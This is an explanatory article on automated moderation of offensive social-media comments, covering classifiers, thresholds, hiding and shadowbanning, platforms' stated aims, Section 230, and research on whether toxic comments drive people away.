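# Automated moderation of offensive comments on social media: its aims, its effects and its cost to open expression

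## How software checks a comment and what can happen to it

Automated moderation uses software to check social media posts against a platform's rules and act on the result, with or without human review. One of its main uses is against offensive comments, meaning the insults, abuse and hateful remarks people write under others' posts, photographs and videos. The software may delete such a comment, hide it, move it down the page or prompt its author to reconsider. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit all have such systems, which often act before anyone has read the comment.

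Automated moderation is disputed. In *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), an introduction for non-specialists, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach accept that large platforms can no longer meet public expectations without it, but they call the systems "opaque, unaccountable and poorly understood".

Platforms automate moderation mainly because of the volume of content. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in those three months, and that it removed less than 1% of them. A reviewer who judged one item every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would get through about 187,000 in the 65 working days of a quarter, so reviewing even 200 billion items would take more than a million people. According to Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques*, Facebook had roughly 15,000 reviewers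 in 2020. Meta has since begun to hand reviewers' work to AI. According to York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), many platforms rapidly adopted automated moderation in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. By 2022, Keller considered it essential for large platforms in *Automated Content Moderation* (2022).

Platforms also use software against spam, copyright infringement, terrorist propaganda and child abuse material. The software often compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known files. This method is of little use against a newly written insult.

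### From posting to appeal

Suppose Maria posts a video about repairing a bicycle chain, and a viewer called Dan comments, "Only a moron would fix it like that. Delete your channel." This example follows a common process, but the scores are invented, and platforms differ in which checks they run and in what order.

The simplest check is a word list. A program compares Dan's comment with a list of banned terms, and if "moron" is among them, the platform may warn Dan, refuse the comment, or silently flag it for a human moderator, as Northeastern University explains. Dan can get past a simple list by typing "m0ron".

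A classifier then checks the comment. This is a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as personal attacks. It has been trained to find statistical patterns in a large number of earlier comments that people labelled as attacks or as acceptable, so it may still identify Dan's comment as a likely attack despite the odd spelling. Its output is a number, commonly a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude enough to make people leave a discussion. Suppose Dan's comment scores 0.86.

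The software acts on a comment only if its score reaches a threshold set by the platform, which may set more than one. If the platform deletes comments that score 0.95 or higher, and hides those that score from 0.80 up to 0.95 and sends them to a reviewer, Dan's comment is hidden and queued for review. The same classifier can lead to what Gorwa and colleagues call "hard" consequences, such as blocking and removal, or "soft" ones, such as flagging and downranking.

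The human reviewer may know or find out things that the score doesn't reflect. Perhaps Dan is Maria's brother and they always talk like this. In that case the software has produced a false positive, meaning that it treated an acceptable comment as a violation. If Dan had written "Some people should stick to walking", the classifier might have given the comment 0.2, and the software would have left it up. If the platform's rules forbid such remarks, that is a false negative, a violation that the software lets through. Maria or another viewer can still report it, but by then people have read it.

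Reviewers cannot look at everything, so much current research concerns which cases should reach them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes dividing the work so that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, settle the easy cases quickly and people take those that need subjective judgement. To separate the two, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes training a second model to predict, from the first model's output, when the first is likely to be wrong. The platform then pays for a human opinion only in those cases.

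Finally, Dan may appeal to the platform, but only if he knows it has acted on his comment. When YouTube removes or restricts a video for breaking its rules, it normally emails the person who posted it and offers an appeal. When a platform only hides a comment, it often doesn't tell the person who posted it, so that person has little chance to appeal.

### What can happen to the comment

| Action | What it means | Who can see the comment afterwards | Does the author learn of it? |
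|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A message asks the author to reconsider before posting | Everyone, if the author posts it anyway | Yes |
| Holding for approval | The comment waits until a page owner or moderator accepts it | The owner or moderators; the public only after approval | Depends on the platform |
| Downranking | The comment moves lower in a thread or feed | Anyone who scrolls far enough | Usually not |
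| Hiding | The comment stays on the platform but leaves the default view | The author, and sometimes friends or anyone who clicks | Usually not |
| Deletion | The comment goes for everyone | No ordinary user; moderators may keep access | Usually yes |
| Account suspension | The author cannot post for a time, or ever again | Depends on whether the platform also removes old comments | Yes |

Moderators can delete a comment openly. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, the line "Comment removed by moderator" replaces the deleted text, so other readers also know that something was there. A moderator usually replies to explain how to appeal, and moderators can still read the original. According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), the third removal within six months brings a temporary ban.

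Hiding varies more between platforms. Facebook's *Comment*, a reference page for programmers, specifies that when the owner of a page hides a comment, its author and the author's friends can still see it. Dan's friends could like his remark and reply to it, and he would have no reason to suspect that Maria's other viewers couldn't see it. Instagram tells people who switch on its Hidden Words setting that the sender of a hidden comment won't know it is hidden, although the comment still counts towards the total under the post. The Independent's *Instagram will automatically hide some comments in attempt to stop bullying* describes a milder version, in which Instagram placed comments that resembled previously reported ones behind a button that any reader could press. The same update increased warnings to people who repeatedly posted such comments.

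A YouTube channel owner can also hide a person, so that other viewers no longer see that person's comments or live chat messages on the channel, and YouTube does not notify the person, the trade news site PPC Land reports. This is close to what users call a shadowban. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) defines a shadowban as a secret ban in which a user keeps posting without knowing that nobody else can see the posts. Platform owners use it when they expect people to get around an open ban.

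Downranking is even harder to notice. According to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), platforms apply it especially to borderline content, which comes close to breaking the rules without clearly doing so, and they typically tell neither the author nor the viewers. Authors therefore have to guess whether it has happened to them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey on how users had diagnosed their own shadowbans: 44% went by a drop in likes, views and similar figures, and 42% had looked for their posts from a second account. A drop is weak evidence, since a dull post loses readers too. Checking from a second account can show that a comment has disappeared, but it reveals little about a ranking that differs from viewer to viewer.

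Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* treats demotion as a legal problem because people can see a removal or a suspension for themselves, but not a demotion. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give a user clear and specific reasons when they remove, disable or demote that user's content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. On paper, that ends silent demotion on those grounds. It seems to leave a gap where page owners filter comments by their own taste. Instagram offers Hidden Words for comments that do not break its guidelines, so when the filter hides one, the platform has no broken term to cite.

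### Who does the work

The platform writes the site-wide rules and runs the classifiers that enforce them. Paid reviewers, many of them contractors in poorer countries, decide the flagged and reported cases that the software does not settle. Companies can train reviewers to make consistent decisions, but their frequent changes to the guidelines make this harder. Repeated exposure to vile material has caused some reviewers psychological harm.

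Reddit leaves much more to volunteers. It has a sitewide policy, but the users who create and maintain each community, or subreddit, also set and enforce their own rules, according to the company's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)* to the state of California. Their chief tool is AutoModerator, a program that each team of moderators configures, usually by listing words, phrases or patterns to look for and what to do when it finds them. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 moderators. They found that moderators relied heavily on AutoModerator. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022) examined 126 subreddits and found that bots removed posts or comments in 118 of them.

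Reddit reported that moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and that automated tools handled 68.6% of those removals, or some 55 million. Some removals had nothing to do with rudeness, since the total includes posts that were off topic or in the wrong format. A simple rule can often catch such posts, but insults need more interpretation. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) describes bots on Reddit as doing routine work under fixed rules while people judge intent, civility and relevance. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) observed that humans still had to fix the program's mistakes.

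On YouTube, the channel owner makes many of the choices. Maria can hold all comments for review, hold none, or choose Basic or Strict, two intermediate settings in which AI holds comments that may be spam, gibberish or inappropriate. She can also block words of her own and approve users whose comments skip these filters. YouTube warns owners in *Learn about comment settings* that the AI will sometimes be wrong. A held comment stays hidden from the public for up to 60 days while it awaits her approval, and the guidance doesn't mention any message to the commenter. If Maria never checks the queue, Dan's remark never appears, and neither does a harmless question that the software misjudged.

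On 26 June 2026 YouTube added AI tools for comments that are already public. A channel owner can now type a phrase of up to 100 characters and find comments with that meaning, even if they use different words. *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes YouTube's example, "comments about my appearance". The owner can also choose a suggested theme, such as "Negative feedback", or select one comment and ask for similar ones. The tools don't remove anything themselves (PPC Land, 2026), but owners have been able to act on comments in bulk since August 2025. Maria could select Dan's insult, find similar comments and hide them all in a few clicks. She would decide what to hide, but from a set of comments the software had selected. That set might include a polite comment saying her method will wreck the chain, depending on how the software measures similarity. YouTube has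 not disclosed the model it uses.

### From word lists to language models

Automatic filters are older than social media. In 1993 a program called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation was accidentally released on Usenet, an early network of discussion boards where users were experimenting with defences against spam. Forums and chat rooms later relied on word filters, which search for fixed strings of letters. These filters find a swear word inside "assistance" or the name of the English town of Penistone, but miss the same word if someone puts a full stop in the middle of it. On a forum for the computer game *Myst*, a filter starred out part of "manuscript", and members adopted the result as a new swear word. Programmers can write exceptions, but a list cannot detect whether a rude word is used in a friendly way. Some early researchers therefore looked for whole constructions, such as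 "you jerk" or "get lost", and counted polite words in a comment's favour, as Gorwa and colleagues recount. Instagram still introduced a word list in September 2016, which users could fill with their own terms or use ready-made, Fortune (2016) reported.

Within a year Instagram had turned to machine learning. It adapted DeepText, which its parent company Facebook had built to tailor people's feeds, to catch offensive comments as soon as they appeared, according to the World Economic Forum's *Instagram's new filter makes internet bullies 'disappear'* (2017). Such classifiers need labelled examples of what they are to find, whereas a large language model can work from a rule written in ordinary words, so it can catch violations that no particular words give away, such as speculative answers in a history forum. Its final verdicts may still be inconsistent, and *Large Language Models in the Abuse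 Detection Pipeline* rates such models more highly at pointing out problem passages for a human to judge. Reddit's Rules Hub, announced in August 2026, uses language models to decide whether a post or comment violates the intent of a community's rule. Moderators write the rule, test it on older posts, and choose whether a suspected violation is sent to their queue, filtered or removed at once, as Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes. More than 700 communities took part in the tests. Reddit does not yet consider the system ready to replace existing tools in its larger or more complicated communities, and The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that AutoModerator will keep enforcing rules until moderators have helped to prove its replacements.

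## What the filters are supposed to protect

When Instagram began using machine learning to filter comments in 2017, it presented the filter as a way to get more people to speak. Kevin Systrom, then its chief executive, announced it on 29 June in *Keeping Instagram a Safe Place for Self-Expression* (2017). He wrote that many users had told the company that toxic comments "discourage you from enjoying Instagram and expressing yourself freely". The filter covered posts and live videos, and anyone could switch it off. In an interview with CBS News, Systrom asked, "Is it free speech just to be mean to someone?" CBS described Instagram as betting that limits on hate speech would produce more expression.

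Other companies give other reasons, and most give several. Their announcements and policies point to five aims: protecting the person under attack, keeping other people from withdrawing, stopping abuse from spreading, sparing human reviewers and keeping advertisers. A filter can serve one aim and fail another. TikTok's Filter All Comments setting, for example, hides every comment on a video until the creator approves it. This spares other viewers the insults the creator rejects, but the creator, who is often the target, has to read them first.

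### The aims in the companies' words

Instagram's next filter, which Systrom announced in 2018, was meant to protect the person a comment targets. It hides attacks on someone's appearance or character and threats to their well-being or health. The filter is on by default, but users can turn it off. It also alerts Instagram to repeated problems so the company can act on them.

Meta, Instagram's parent company, gives a similar reason in its *Bullying and Harassment* policy, which says that bullying "prevents people from feeling safe and respected". How much protection people get depends on who they are. Meta wants to allow criticism of people in the news, so it removes only severe attacks and some attacks that directly tag the person when the target is a public figure, a category that includes anyone with more than a million followers. Private individuals get more protection, and private minors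 get the most. Meta removes some insults to private adults, including negative claims about their character or ability, only if the target reports them. Dan's "Only a moron would fix it like that" probably belongs to this class. If Maria had posted her video on Facebook as a private adult, his comment would have counted as a violation only once she reported it, and no software could have reliably predicted whether she would.

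Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds tools against harassment, censorship and other threats to open society, put more weight on keeping people in the conversation. In 2017 it launched Perspective, a free service that scores comments for toxicity. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, asks readers to imagine discussing the news with friends while someone shouts in their face whenever they speak, and concludes, "You'd probably leave the conversation." Perspective's home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, went further and warned that abuse forces "already marginalized people offline". The service will close after 31 December 2026 because, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen.

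Meta and TikTok both worry that users will be silenced. Meta writes in its *Community Standards* that threats can "intimidate, exclude or silence others", although it also calls its commitment to expression "paramount". Presser (2025) of TikTok argued in *New tools to protect and support TikTok creators* that creators who feel safe can share their stories freely. The company was introducing Creator Care Mode, a setting that filters comments the software identifies as offensive, inappropriate or profane. It also filters comments from people whose earlier comments were reported, deleted or disliked, and it learns from what each creator deletes. TikTok depends on its creators' videos, so it has a business reason to worry more about creators falling silent than about commenters doing so.

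Jigsaw's Yasmin Green made the argument about spreading in a 2017 interview with Refinery29. Green cited research in which earlier exposure to harassing comments triggered antisocial behaviour, and concluded that single instances of toxicity can turn a whole environment toxic. Some companies want good behaviour to spread instead. Tara Wadhwa, TikTok's US policy director, introduced the comment controls in 2021, hoping for an environment where people "support and lift each other up". The neighbourhood network Nextdoor made it its purpose to "cultivate a kinder world where everyone has a neighborhood they can rely on", though it now gives its mission as "activate the power of local". Nextdoor's *Cultivating a kinder world where everyone has a neighborhood* describes two prompts that serve the earlier purpose. One appears when a member's draft contains potentially hurtful language. The other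 appears before the member has written anything, when software predicts that a thread is about to turn hostile. Kindness is a more demanding standard than the absence of attacks, since a blunt comment that Maria's method will ruin the chain attacks nobody but is hardly kind.

Filters are meant to spare reviewers, partly because staff can read only so many comments. When Google launched Perspective, staff at The New York Times were reading about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about 10% of its articles to comments. Other news sites had closed their comment sections. Faster review could therefore allow more speech. Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, still described the tool in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* as a way to help moderators flag comments for review. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*,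 Feerst adds that software can reduce reviewers' trauma and the company's costs. Feerst thinks a large platform could save a few billion dollars a year, enough to turn a "terrible idea" into a business that might make money.

Companies talk less openly about advertisers. Instagram came close in 2017, when it published a second version of its announcement for businesses, many of which had reportedly said that toxic comments discouraged them from posting and "expressing their brand freely". It is less clear that advertisers leave when comments turn nasty. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) look at what happened after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and many advertisers voiced concern about what would appear beside their ads. The average price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023,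 then rose to $2.23 in 2024. The researchers treat this as anecdotal evidence that advertisers respond weakly to toxicity, but much else changed at Twitter in those years, so the prices are not conclusive. They also ran an experiment with a browser extension and found that people saw fewer ads when it hid toxic content. A platform that wants to please advertisers may therefore have a financial reason to leave some abuse up.

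### Section 230

American law has encouraged private filtering since 1996, when the U.S. Congress passed *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*. The section is best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users write, but its heading is "Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material". Its declared aims include encouraging technologies that give users the most control over what they receive, and removing disincentives to blocking and filtering tools that parents can use. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Congress wanted both to promote the internet and to protect users from offensive material.

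Section 230 offers platforms two main protections. The first prevents anyone from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains that a federal appeals court, in *Zeran v. America Online*, read this as barring lawsuits over a publisher's usual editorial decisions, including decisions to withdraw content. The second protects voluntary, good-faith action to restrict material that the platform considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The Congressional Research Service describes this protection as more limited because it covers only good-faith removals.

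The second protection depends on what the platform *considers* objectionable, so Dan could not defeat it just by proving that his insult was lawful or that most people would have laughed at it. It covers a "provider or user", so it also seems to protect Maria when she hides a comment on her own channel. Another clause covers those who supply others with the technical means to filter. But Section 230 does not require anyone to filter, and a platform that relies on it does not have to show that its filter works.

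There is now a dispute over how early in a case Section 230 protects a company. On 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial court refuses it the section's protection. Meta had tried to do so in the middle of litigation over social media addiction. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court reasoned that the section can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Cope argues that Meta can afford a long lawsuit but smaller services will have to pay for cases they would eventually win, and expects this to push them towards taking down users' speech. This is an advocate's prediction,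 but if it is right, platforms will have a motive for filtering that has little to do with Maria or anyone else in the conversation.

### The case for filtering

The companies' aims can be combined into one argument with five premises:

1. Attacks in comments do harm. They hurt their targets, drive other people out of the conversation and provoke further attacks.
2. Software can recognise attacks accurately enough to act on them.
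3. When software deletes, hides or downranks attacks, people see fewer of them.
4. People who see fewer attacks, or who face a sanction for writing one, behave better and take part more.
5. These gains outweigh the loss of acceptable and lawful speech.

To spare a user an insult, a platform only has to recognise it and hide it before she reads it, whether or not the person who wrote it becomes any politer. Instagram has a more ambitious aim, which it can achieve only if people who see less abuse go on to say more, and if what they say makes up for what the filter removes.

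Recognition errors weaken the argument because missed attacks leave the harm in place and false positives add to the lost speech. Feerst sees a deeper problem where people disagree about what counts as hate speech. There may then be no agreed answer for software to match, and automation would only deliver "the same controversial outcomes more quickly".

The last premise also depends on what would happen without a filter. If a newspaper would otherwise close its comments, even a clumsy filter may give readers more opportunity to speak. On a site where Maria could block Dan herself, the same filter is harder to justify.

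### Whether attacks hurt people and drive them away

Surveys leave little doubt that online abuse is common. When Google launched Perspective, it cited a report in which 72% of American internet users had witnessed online harassment, nearly half had experienced it, and almost a third censored their own posts for fear of retribution. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* cites a similar figure, that online hate and harassment had affected 48% of internet users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Anti-Defamation League, a campaign group against antisemitism and other hatred, in which a majority of social media users reported that they had ever been harassed online.

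These figures show how many people remember being harassed, but "some form of harassment" may be one insult or a year of threats. People who fear retribution may also be worried about their employer or their family, not only about rude comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, people judged random comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. Those who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a comment as toxic, as were young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+. Harassment could make people more alert to abuse, or more alert people could report more harassment, and the survey result would be the same either way.

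Finding out whether attacks change what people do requires observing their behaviour. For *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) collected all 57 million comments made over 20 years on the user talk pages of 8.5 million editors, in the English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Russian editions. Volunteers leave messages for one another on these pages, so a toxic comment there usually has a clear addressee. The researchers recovered the comments from the pages' revision histories, which preserve even those the owner later deleted, and used software to identify the toxic ones.

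They then counted each editor's active days, meaning days with at least one edit, in the 100 days before and after a toxic comment. A simple comparison would mislead, because editors tend to drift away in any case. So the researchers chose a comparison group of editors who had received a non-toxic comment and had been equally active beforehand. The estimated effect is

Δ = (active days after − before, toxic comment) − (active days after − before, non-toxic comment).

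Suppose both groups average 20 active days beforehand, and afterwards the insulted editors average 17 and the others 18. Then Δ is −3 − (−2) = −1, or one lost day per editor. (These figures are invented.) The actual estimates were negative and statistically significant in all six editions:

| Wikipedia edition | Active days lost per editor in 100 days | Editors who received a toxic comment and entered the comparison |
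|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 36,332 |
| German | 0.5 | 10,346 |
| French | 1.9 | 2,239 |
| Spanish | 0.6 | 2,446 |
| Italian | 0.3 | 3,567 |
| Russian | 1.2 | 1,134 |

Smirnov and colleagues warn against ranking the editions by these numbers, since the same toxicity score may reflect different levels of toxicity in different languages. Multiplied by the number of people who received at least one toxic comment, the losses range from 5 "human-years" in the Russian edition to 265 in the English one. A human-year is 365 days with at least one edit each, which may be much less than a year's work.

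A loss of one day in a hundred is small, but it is an average that includes both people who carry on after an insult and people who never return. Newcomers are the most likely to leave. On the English Wikipedia, 47% of editors leave after their first contribution anyway, compared with 0.7% after their hundredth. The risk of leaving was higher after a toxic comment at every stage. Editors who received one after their first or second contribution were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who didn't.

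Smirnov and colleagues concede that a wider quarrel might cause both the toxic comment and the editor's withdrawal. For example, someone might undo a newcomer's poor edit and call the newcomer an idiot, and the newcomer might then leave. The undoing alone might have been enough, since earlier research they cite found that rejecting newcomers' work drives them away. Matching editors by activity does not remove this problem. The comparison group's comments could have been anything from thanks to a polite correction, so its members may have had a friendlier experience in other ways too. The loss was larger when the researchers counted only more severely toxic comments, as one would expect if insults drive editors away, but those comments probably also come with worse quarrels.

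Editors themselves blame harassment. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians. Among those who had witnessed harassment, 20% said they had stopped contributing for a while, 17% had considered leaving and 5% had stopped altogether. Participation was voluntary, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, while many who had left for good would never have seen the questions. Together with the activity data, the survey makes it likely that attacks drive some people off Wikipedia, but it is uncertain what share of the lost days is due to insults alone.

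Smirnov and colleagues also built a simulation in which editors join, contribute and leave at rates taken from the real data. When every contribution carried the departure risk found after toxic comments, the community shrank to almost nobody. That scenario is extreme, and the model assumes that toxic comments cause the whole difference in risk, which is in doubt. In a more realistic scenario, a campaign targeting only newcomers, after their first and second contributions, could significantly reduce the number of active editors.

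Wikipedia also differs from a comment section in that its editors are building something together, so their absence is noticeable when they leave. Someone who stops commenting on bicycle videos may still watch them.

### Whether attacks harm bystanders and spread

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found mixed results for people who merely come across abuse. In a survey experiment with 4,120 participants, they varied the number and kind of toxic posts each person saw. Some people saw a hateful post without swearing, and others saw a profane post without hatred. The researchers recorded whether participants clicked to read the comments beneath. They also asked how much money each would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts, reasoning that people demand more for an unpleasant job.

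Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18% relative to the average, even though they knew that clicking earned them nothing. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, but profanity made no significant difference. Participants rated the hateful post as less entertaining than a comparable harmless one, and the profane post as more entertaining. The premise that offensive comments harm their readers therefore seems better supported for hateful comments than for profane ones. However, the participants were strangers reading posts about other people, and someone reading an insult aimed at them is in a different position.

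Companies are more confident than the evidence warrants that abusive comments provoke more abuse. Green told Refinery29 that a quarter of the posts flagged as abusive came from people with no record of abuse, and inferred that ordinary people write much of it. But the other three quarters came from people with a record, which suggests that a fairly stable group of offenders matters at least as much as abuse spreading from one user to another. People in the same thread may also turn nasty because they are all angry about the same news, rather than because of each other's comments.

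Experiments can separate these explanations, but their results conflict. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a 2021 survey experiment as evidence of contagion, and in their own browser-extension study, people who saw less toxicity also wrote less toxic posts and comments. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports two trials on Nextdoor that found no effect on how much offensive content members created. Nextdoor members use their real names and rarely see offensive posts, so perhaps they saw too few to be influenced by them. For now, contagion is plausible in some settings but has not been shown to be a general effect.

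The first premise therefore holds only in part. Abuse is common and probably drives away some of its targets, especially newcomers, while its effect on onlookers depends on the kind of abuse. This gives a platform a reason to protect Maria, but much less reason to expect that removing Dan's comment will make everyone else more civil.

### What community health means

Platforms often describe their aims in terms of health. Perspective promised to help ensure "healthy dialogue", and companies speak of the health of a community or its conversation. The term is useful only if someone can say what would count as an improvement. The two Nextdoor trials offer a model, because the researchers turned Instagram's and TikTok's stated goals into measurable questions about whether filtering makes people take part more, write less offensive content, and visit more often. Adding exposure and wellbeing gives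 community health five parts.

| Outcome | What researchers can count | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to abuse | Views of offensive posts and comments | A view by the target counts the same as a view by a stranger |
| Visits | Sessions on the platform, or time spent there | People may come back to watch a fight |
| Participation | Posts, comments and reactions | A quarrel produces many comments from few people |
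| Offensive content created | Comments that members report, or that score above a threshold | Members may stop reporting, or learn to write insults that the software misses |
| Members' wellbeing | Answers to surveys about how people feel | People who have left are hard to ask |

The Nextdoor researchers measured the first four. They did not measure wellbeing or members' opinion of their neighbours, and they acknowledge that filtering might have changed either. They also defined offensive content differently in their two trials. In one, it was anything that at least one member had reported as hurtful or harmful. In the other, content that members created counted as offensive if its toxicity score was at least 0.60.

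The data on visits and participation that companies already record for business reasons can be a poor measure of users' wellbeing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist opening the comments and replying. More toxicity makes this person more active and less happy. By the same reasoning, a fall in time spent on a platform after it hides abuse could mean that its users are better off.

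Companies have more often publicised how much they remove. Suppose people write 10,000 attacks in January and the software removes 6,000, then in February people write 20,000 and it removes 9,000. Removals have risen by half, but the number of attacks left on the platform has risen from 4,000 to 11,000. The number of removals would also rise if the company banned more kinds of remark or wrongly deleted more harmless ones, and it would fall if people became more polite.

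The share of violations that software finds before users report them is no better a measure. At a hearing of the US Congress in March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta, said that AI rather than a person took down more than 95% of the hate speech that the company removed. Feerst quotes the figure and remarks drily that it sounds high. But it is a percentage of removals, not of all hate speech. If a platform contains 1,000 hateful comments and removes 100, of which software found 95, it can report 95% while 900 remain. The percentage also rises when users stop reporting, because fewer removals then begin with a report. And it doesn't show how many people read a comment before it was removed, or whether the removed comments were hateful.

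Meta has used a better measure of exposure, called prevalence, which is the estimated share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. An insult that 10,000 people read before Meta deletes it counts as one removal but as 10,000 views in the estimate of prevalence. Davis and Bhattacharyya (2021), in *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, announced that Meta would publish the prevalence of bullying and harassment for the first time, as a benchmark for whether it was reducing the problem. They also called bullying one of the hardest problems to address, because so much depends on context. A reviewer who sees Dan's remark in a sample cannot tell whether Maria minded it, and under Meta's policy that may decide whether it broke a rule. Prevalence also depends on what Meta bans. If Meta began to permit an insult that it used to ban, prevalence would fall even if users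 saw the same content as before.

Some critics distrust the medical vocabulary itself, with good reason. Calling a comment toxic makes its removal sound like hygiene and discourages people from weighing the comment's merits. *Health and toxicity in content moderation* (Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie, 2024) examines how the metaphors of health and toxicity are used to justify moderation. A toxicity score also has harm built into its definition, which refers to people leaving a discussion. The people who labelled Perspective's training comments only predicted such departures, whereas Smirnov and colleagues later observed them on Wikipedia.

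Calling a community "healthy" implies that one condition is good for all its members. Yet the participants who enjoyed the profane post and those who would rather not see it may belong to the same community. The metaphor does draw attention to damage that builds up over many comments, none of which would justify action alone, and the five outcomes make it partly testable. But someone still has to decide how much of one outcome to trade for another. If Nextdoor hid the insults in a dispute about a new bike lane, and its members then felt better but argued less about the lane, the measurements alone could not show whether the neighbourhood had become healthier.

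## Offence, incivility, personal attack and hate speech

The case for filtering requires software that can recognise attacks accurately, and whether it can depends on what counts as an attack. Companies and researchers use half a dozen overlapping terms for bad comments. Some describe the text and some describe its effect on a reader, while "harassment" often describes a pattern across several comments.

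### Six notions

Offence is a reader's reaction. A comment offends someone who feels insulted or demeaned by it, while the next reader may find it funny.

Incivility is a rude way of expressing a view, whatever the view is. Under the test in Rossini's *Beyond Incivility*, a comment is uncivil because of some feature, such as a vulgar word or an insulting name, that could be removed without changing the substance. "You've closed the bike lane, you idiot" still makes its complaint without the last two words. But Vargiu, Nai and Garzia argue in *Incivility Does Not Exist* that incivility exists only as a perception that depends on context. In their experiment, 1,884 Americans judged a political candidate's attack as more uncivil if the researchers had described the candidate as more aggressive.

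A personal attack insults or demeans a particular person rather than answering what they said. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) labelled Reddit comments using a list of signs that included vulgar insults, ridicule, condescension and accusations of stupidity, ignorance or faulty logic. A merely rude comment also counted as an attack if it didn't engage with the comment it answered. This definition is wide. "You've confused correlation with causation again" accuses someone of faulty logic, and a platform that deleted every such remark would delete a good deal of ordinary argument.

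Hate speech attacks people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion, race or sexual orientation. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from toxicity, which covers rude or unreasonable language in general. Dan attacks Maria personally if he calls her a moron, but he attacks women as a group if he writes that they are too stupid to repair bicycles, even though that comment contains no swear word.

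Harassment is most usefully defined as a pattern of hostile conduct towards someone over time, but surveys often use the word more loosely. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) cites a Pew Research Center survey that counts being called an offensive name as harassment, along with stalking and sustained abuse. This looser usage leaves no separate word for several hundred people each sending the same person one unpleasant remark.

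Intolerance denies other people's equal standing. For Rossini, it includes speech that derogates or silences groups because of who they are, attacks on individual rights, and incitement to violence. Hate speech is one kind. Rossini also gives the example of a claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which expresses no hatred and need not be rude.

### Rude speech and intolerant speech

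Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, drew a similar line between manner and substance but used different names. Papacharissi calls bad manners "impoliteness" and reserves "incivility" for disrespect towards the collective traditions of democracy, which is close to what Rossini calls intolerance. A message counted as uncivil if its writer threatened democracy (for example, by proposing to overthrow a democratic government by force), stereotyped people, or threatened other people's rights (such as their freedom to speak).

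Two coders applied these questions to 268 messages from political newsgroups. They found 59 impolite messages and 38 uncivil ones. Since 80 messages were impolite, uncivil or both, 17 must have been both. The other 21 uncivil messages, more than half, had none of the coders' listed signs of rudeness, which included name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm and capital letters. A filter that looked only for rudeness would have missed those 21 and flagged 42 messages that were impolite but not uncivil. These figures suggest that rudeness is a poor guide to intolerance, though the sample is small and old, and the question about stereotypes is broad enough to catch someone who dismisses an opponent as a "liberal".

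Ordinary users also seem to care about the difference between incivility and intolerance. In *Differential perceptions of and reactions to incivil and intolerant user comments*, Kümpel and Unkel (2023) showed manipulated comments to a nationally representative sample of 964 German internet users. Participants rated comments containing an offensive stereotype or a violent threat as more offensive and more harmful to society, and were more inclined to delete them. Profanity and attacks on an argument had no such consistent effect. But these are milder than insulting a person, so the experiment doesn't show that users would tolerate personal insults.

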